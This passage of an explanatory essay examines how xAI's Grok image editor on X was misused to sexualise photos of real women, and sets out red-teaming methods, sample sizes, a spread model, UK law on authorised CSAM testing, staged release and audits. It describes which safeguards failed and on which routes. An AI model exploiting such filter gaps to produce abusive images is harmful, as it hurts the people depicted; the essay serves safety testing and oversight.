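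Some humiliating edits are hard to recognise without knowing the context. A picture that seems like a harmless joke to a grader may be a threat from a former partner. Survivors and people who support them can explain how abusers choose photographs, what they ask for after a refusal and what they do with the result. Survivors and supporters can also help write test scenarios without having to look at the images the tests produce.

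OpenAI used this kind of expertise for a different danger in April 2026, when it asked a bioweapons expert to judge whether pictures from Images 2.0 could help a novice make dangerous substances. It tightened its safeguards after the expert found a few that might. The card mentions no comparable review by a specialist in sexual abuse, though OpenAI may have consulted one without saying so. Such a review would have been just as relevant to a product that edits photographs of people.

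Testers also need to pair every abusive scenario with a harmless one. They could request a new swimsuit in a shop's catalogue photograph, a medical illustration, or a different dress in a picture of a volunteer who has agreed to the change. If a request looks identical with and without consent, testers should record it as unsolved rather than as proof that the filter works. The company then has to decide whether to refuse the request in both cases or ask for better evidence of consent.

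Google requires such evidence from users who make a digital avatar of themselves. They must record their own face and voice and read a series of numbers aloud, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*. This makes it harder to create someone else's avatar from a photograph found online. The same check would be too much trouble for brightening a holiday picture, but might be reasonable for edits that change what a person is wearing.

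### Testing every route and measuring spread

Grok's safeguards differed between the public account, the chatbot on X and the standalone app, so testers can learn little about one from results on another. A new button also needs testing, even if it leads to an existing model, because it can expose the model to different users and to other people's photographs.

Three routes, free and paid accounts, pictures of men and women, and five kinds of edit make 60 combinations to test. To limit the plausible miss rate to 1% in each one, a developer needs 300 tests per combination with no misses, or 18,000 in total. That is a lot for human testers, but computing power was not the obstacle, since the New York Times's total implies that @Grok made more than 20,000 pictures an hour in early January. The developer would need people to check a sample of the automatic judgements, and would have to repeat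 the tests when it changed the model or filters.

Counting generated pictures is still not enough for a public tool, because each picture may inspire more requests. Let p be the share of abusive requests that get through, and c the average number of new requests prompted by each published picture. If pc is less than 1, one initial request eventually leads to

p / (1 − pc)

pictures. With c = 1 and p = 0.9, that is nine pictures. Halving p to 0.45 cuts the number to about 0.8, a fall of 91%. In a private app where nobody copies anyone else, halving p would only halve the number of pictures.

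Nobody has measured c for Grok, and it would fall as people lost interest. But the example suggests that a filter prevents more abuse on a public feed than a private test would indicate. If pc is 1 or more, the number of pictures keeps growing until the trend fades or the company intervenes. A company could estimate c during a limited release by checking how often one abusive request follows another in the same thread.

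X could also have practised removing abusive images before launch. Staff could have posted harmless pictures of consenting colleagues, labelled them as abusive in the test system, reported them, and recorded how many people saw each one before X removed it. Li and colleagues ran a similar test from outside the company in 2024 with pictures of invented women, and X removed none of those they reported as nonconsensual nudity. If X had got the same result in a rehearsal, it would have known that it couldn't rely on removal to make up for a weak filter.

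### How to test for child sexual abuse material

A developer can lawfully test most edits to images of adults by using volunteers, as Reuters and CBS News did, or invented people. Testing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is much harder because the images are illegal. British testers risk committing an offence even if they create such an image by accident, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). The foundation, a charity that finds CSAM online and works to remove it, wants developers and child-protection groups to be able to test models thoroughly.

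The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledges that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" under these restrictions. The government first proposed a power to authorise tests of CSAM generators, then extended the proposal in November 2025 to cover extreme pornography and nonconsensual images of adults, according to a letter from the Home Office minister Hanson (*Crime and Policing Bill*, 2025). The authorised testers could include AI developers and charities, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025).

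The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. This power came into force on June 29. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation and create fines for people who break the conditions. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and the government had apparently not published any by early December. Without them, the Act doesn't protect anyone who runs such a test.

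Strict conditions on testing are justified because testers may create illegal pictures that could leak or distress the people who check them, and an abuser could try to use "testing" as an excuse. The UK Government considers the possibility that an authorised tester might ignore the safety rules. Authorised testers would therefore need secure computers, rules on deletion and a limit on how many people see the results.

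The power permits testing but doesn't require any company to do it. Some campaigners wanted the government to go further, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The defence also covers only British offences, so it wouldn't allow an American company to run the same tests in California.

Developers can test the parts of a system separately without waiting for authorisation. They can switch off image generation, send the input filter a request with a lawful, ordinary photograph of a child, and record whether the filter blocks it. They can measure how often the age detector mistakes teenagers for adults. They can also use harmless substitutes to study which concepts a model can combine, as Creţu and colleagues did with children wearing glasses. These tests don't prove that the complete system is safe, but they could have revealed a filter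 that relied too heavily on the word "child".

### Staged release and outside audits

Some failures appear only once people start using a product, so a developer can release a limited version first. Google released Omni Flash without the ability to change what people say in a video while it worked on how to offer this safely. Google DeepMind's model card describes the restriction as temporary. xAI could have let @Grok edit only photographs posted by the person making the request. This would not have required a new kind of classifier, because X already knew which account had posted each picture. Someone could still have copied and reposted another person's photograph, but that would have taken an extra step.

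xAI had eight months of experience with public editing before it added the button in December 2025, and it went ahead despite the early complaints. A staged release protects people only if the company decides in advance what result would make it pause, and then looks for that result.

Staff could have run a simple check by examining 100 random pictures from @Grok each day and suspending editing if more than five sexualised a real person. If the true rate were 2%, this rule would suspend editing by chance about one day in 65. In early January, at least 41% of the account's pictures were sexualised images of women, so a sample would have contained about 41 of them. Even if only half of those showed real people, the check would almost certainly have led to a suspension. The companies instead introduced their first substantial limits eleven days after starting their crisis protocol.

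X Corp.'s later account of that response illustrates why outsiders should check such results. In its updated privacy assessment, the company wrote that the incident "evidences the effectiveness" of its response protocol, but the Commissioner disagreed. The companies have since agreed to annual outside audits, which should provide a better check because they are to cover all three routes to Grok and include statistics on how well the safeguards work.

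A yearly audit is too slow on its own. Between the spring and Christmas of 2025, xAI let @Grok edit photographs, replaced its image model and put an editing button on other people's pictures, all of which could have happened between two annual audits. An auditor should examine each major change before launch, with access to the filters' settings and to records of refused requests. Without those records, the auditor could not calculate a miss rate, just as the researchers who counted public posts could not.

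Governments could make some of this compulsory. The law firm Wiggin describes a British measure that gives ministers the power to make regulations reducing the risks from illegal AI-generated content, and those regulations could include standards for release. Under European law, companies are already expected to show that their safeguards work. A useful standard would specify which kinds of edit to test and the minimum number of tests for each route, and would require companies to publish both misses and wrong refusals. The requirements could be lighter for a small company whose editor runs in a private app than for one that publishes directly to a network with hundreds of millions of users.

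### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Developers can reasonably object that no test predicts everything people will do with a new tool. The surge on X seems to have grown out of a joke and a marketing trend, and both would have been hard to predict before release. Companies also receive many warnings about harms that never become widespread, and if every warning delayed a launch, useful products would arrive late or not at all. Hindsight also makes the warning that mattered seem more obvious than it was.

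The objection that testers can't predict new forms of abuse is weak in this case because the misuse had already happened. Journalists reported in May 2025 that people were using @Grok to undress women in photographs, two months before xAI released Grok Imagine and seven months before it added the button. A post about the misuse in June drew more than 27 million views, so the companies had evidence that it could attract a huge audience. They only needed to check whether the next version still allowed it.

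Tests before release are more likely to miss harms that nobody has reported yet. A test written in 2025 might well have left out the captivity scenes that WIRED later found on Grok's website. Testers who are free to experiment may discover some new kinds of abuse, and reviewing daily samples can catch others after launch, but a few people will be harmed first. The company can keep the number of victims small by adding each new kind of abuse to its tests and withdrawing the feature until it passes.

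It is less certain that a test would have changed xAI's decision. The company's rules did not clearly forbid bikini edits, and Musk was reportedly unhappy about restrictions on the image generator. If a tester had requested ten bikini edits and received them all, xAI might have counted them as successes. To prevent that, someone outside the product team would have needed to define such edits as failures before the test began, and to have the authority to stop the launch.
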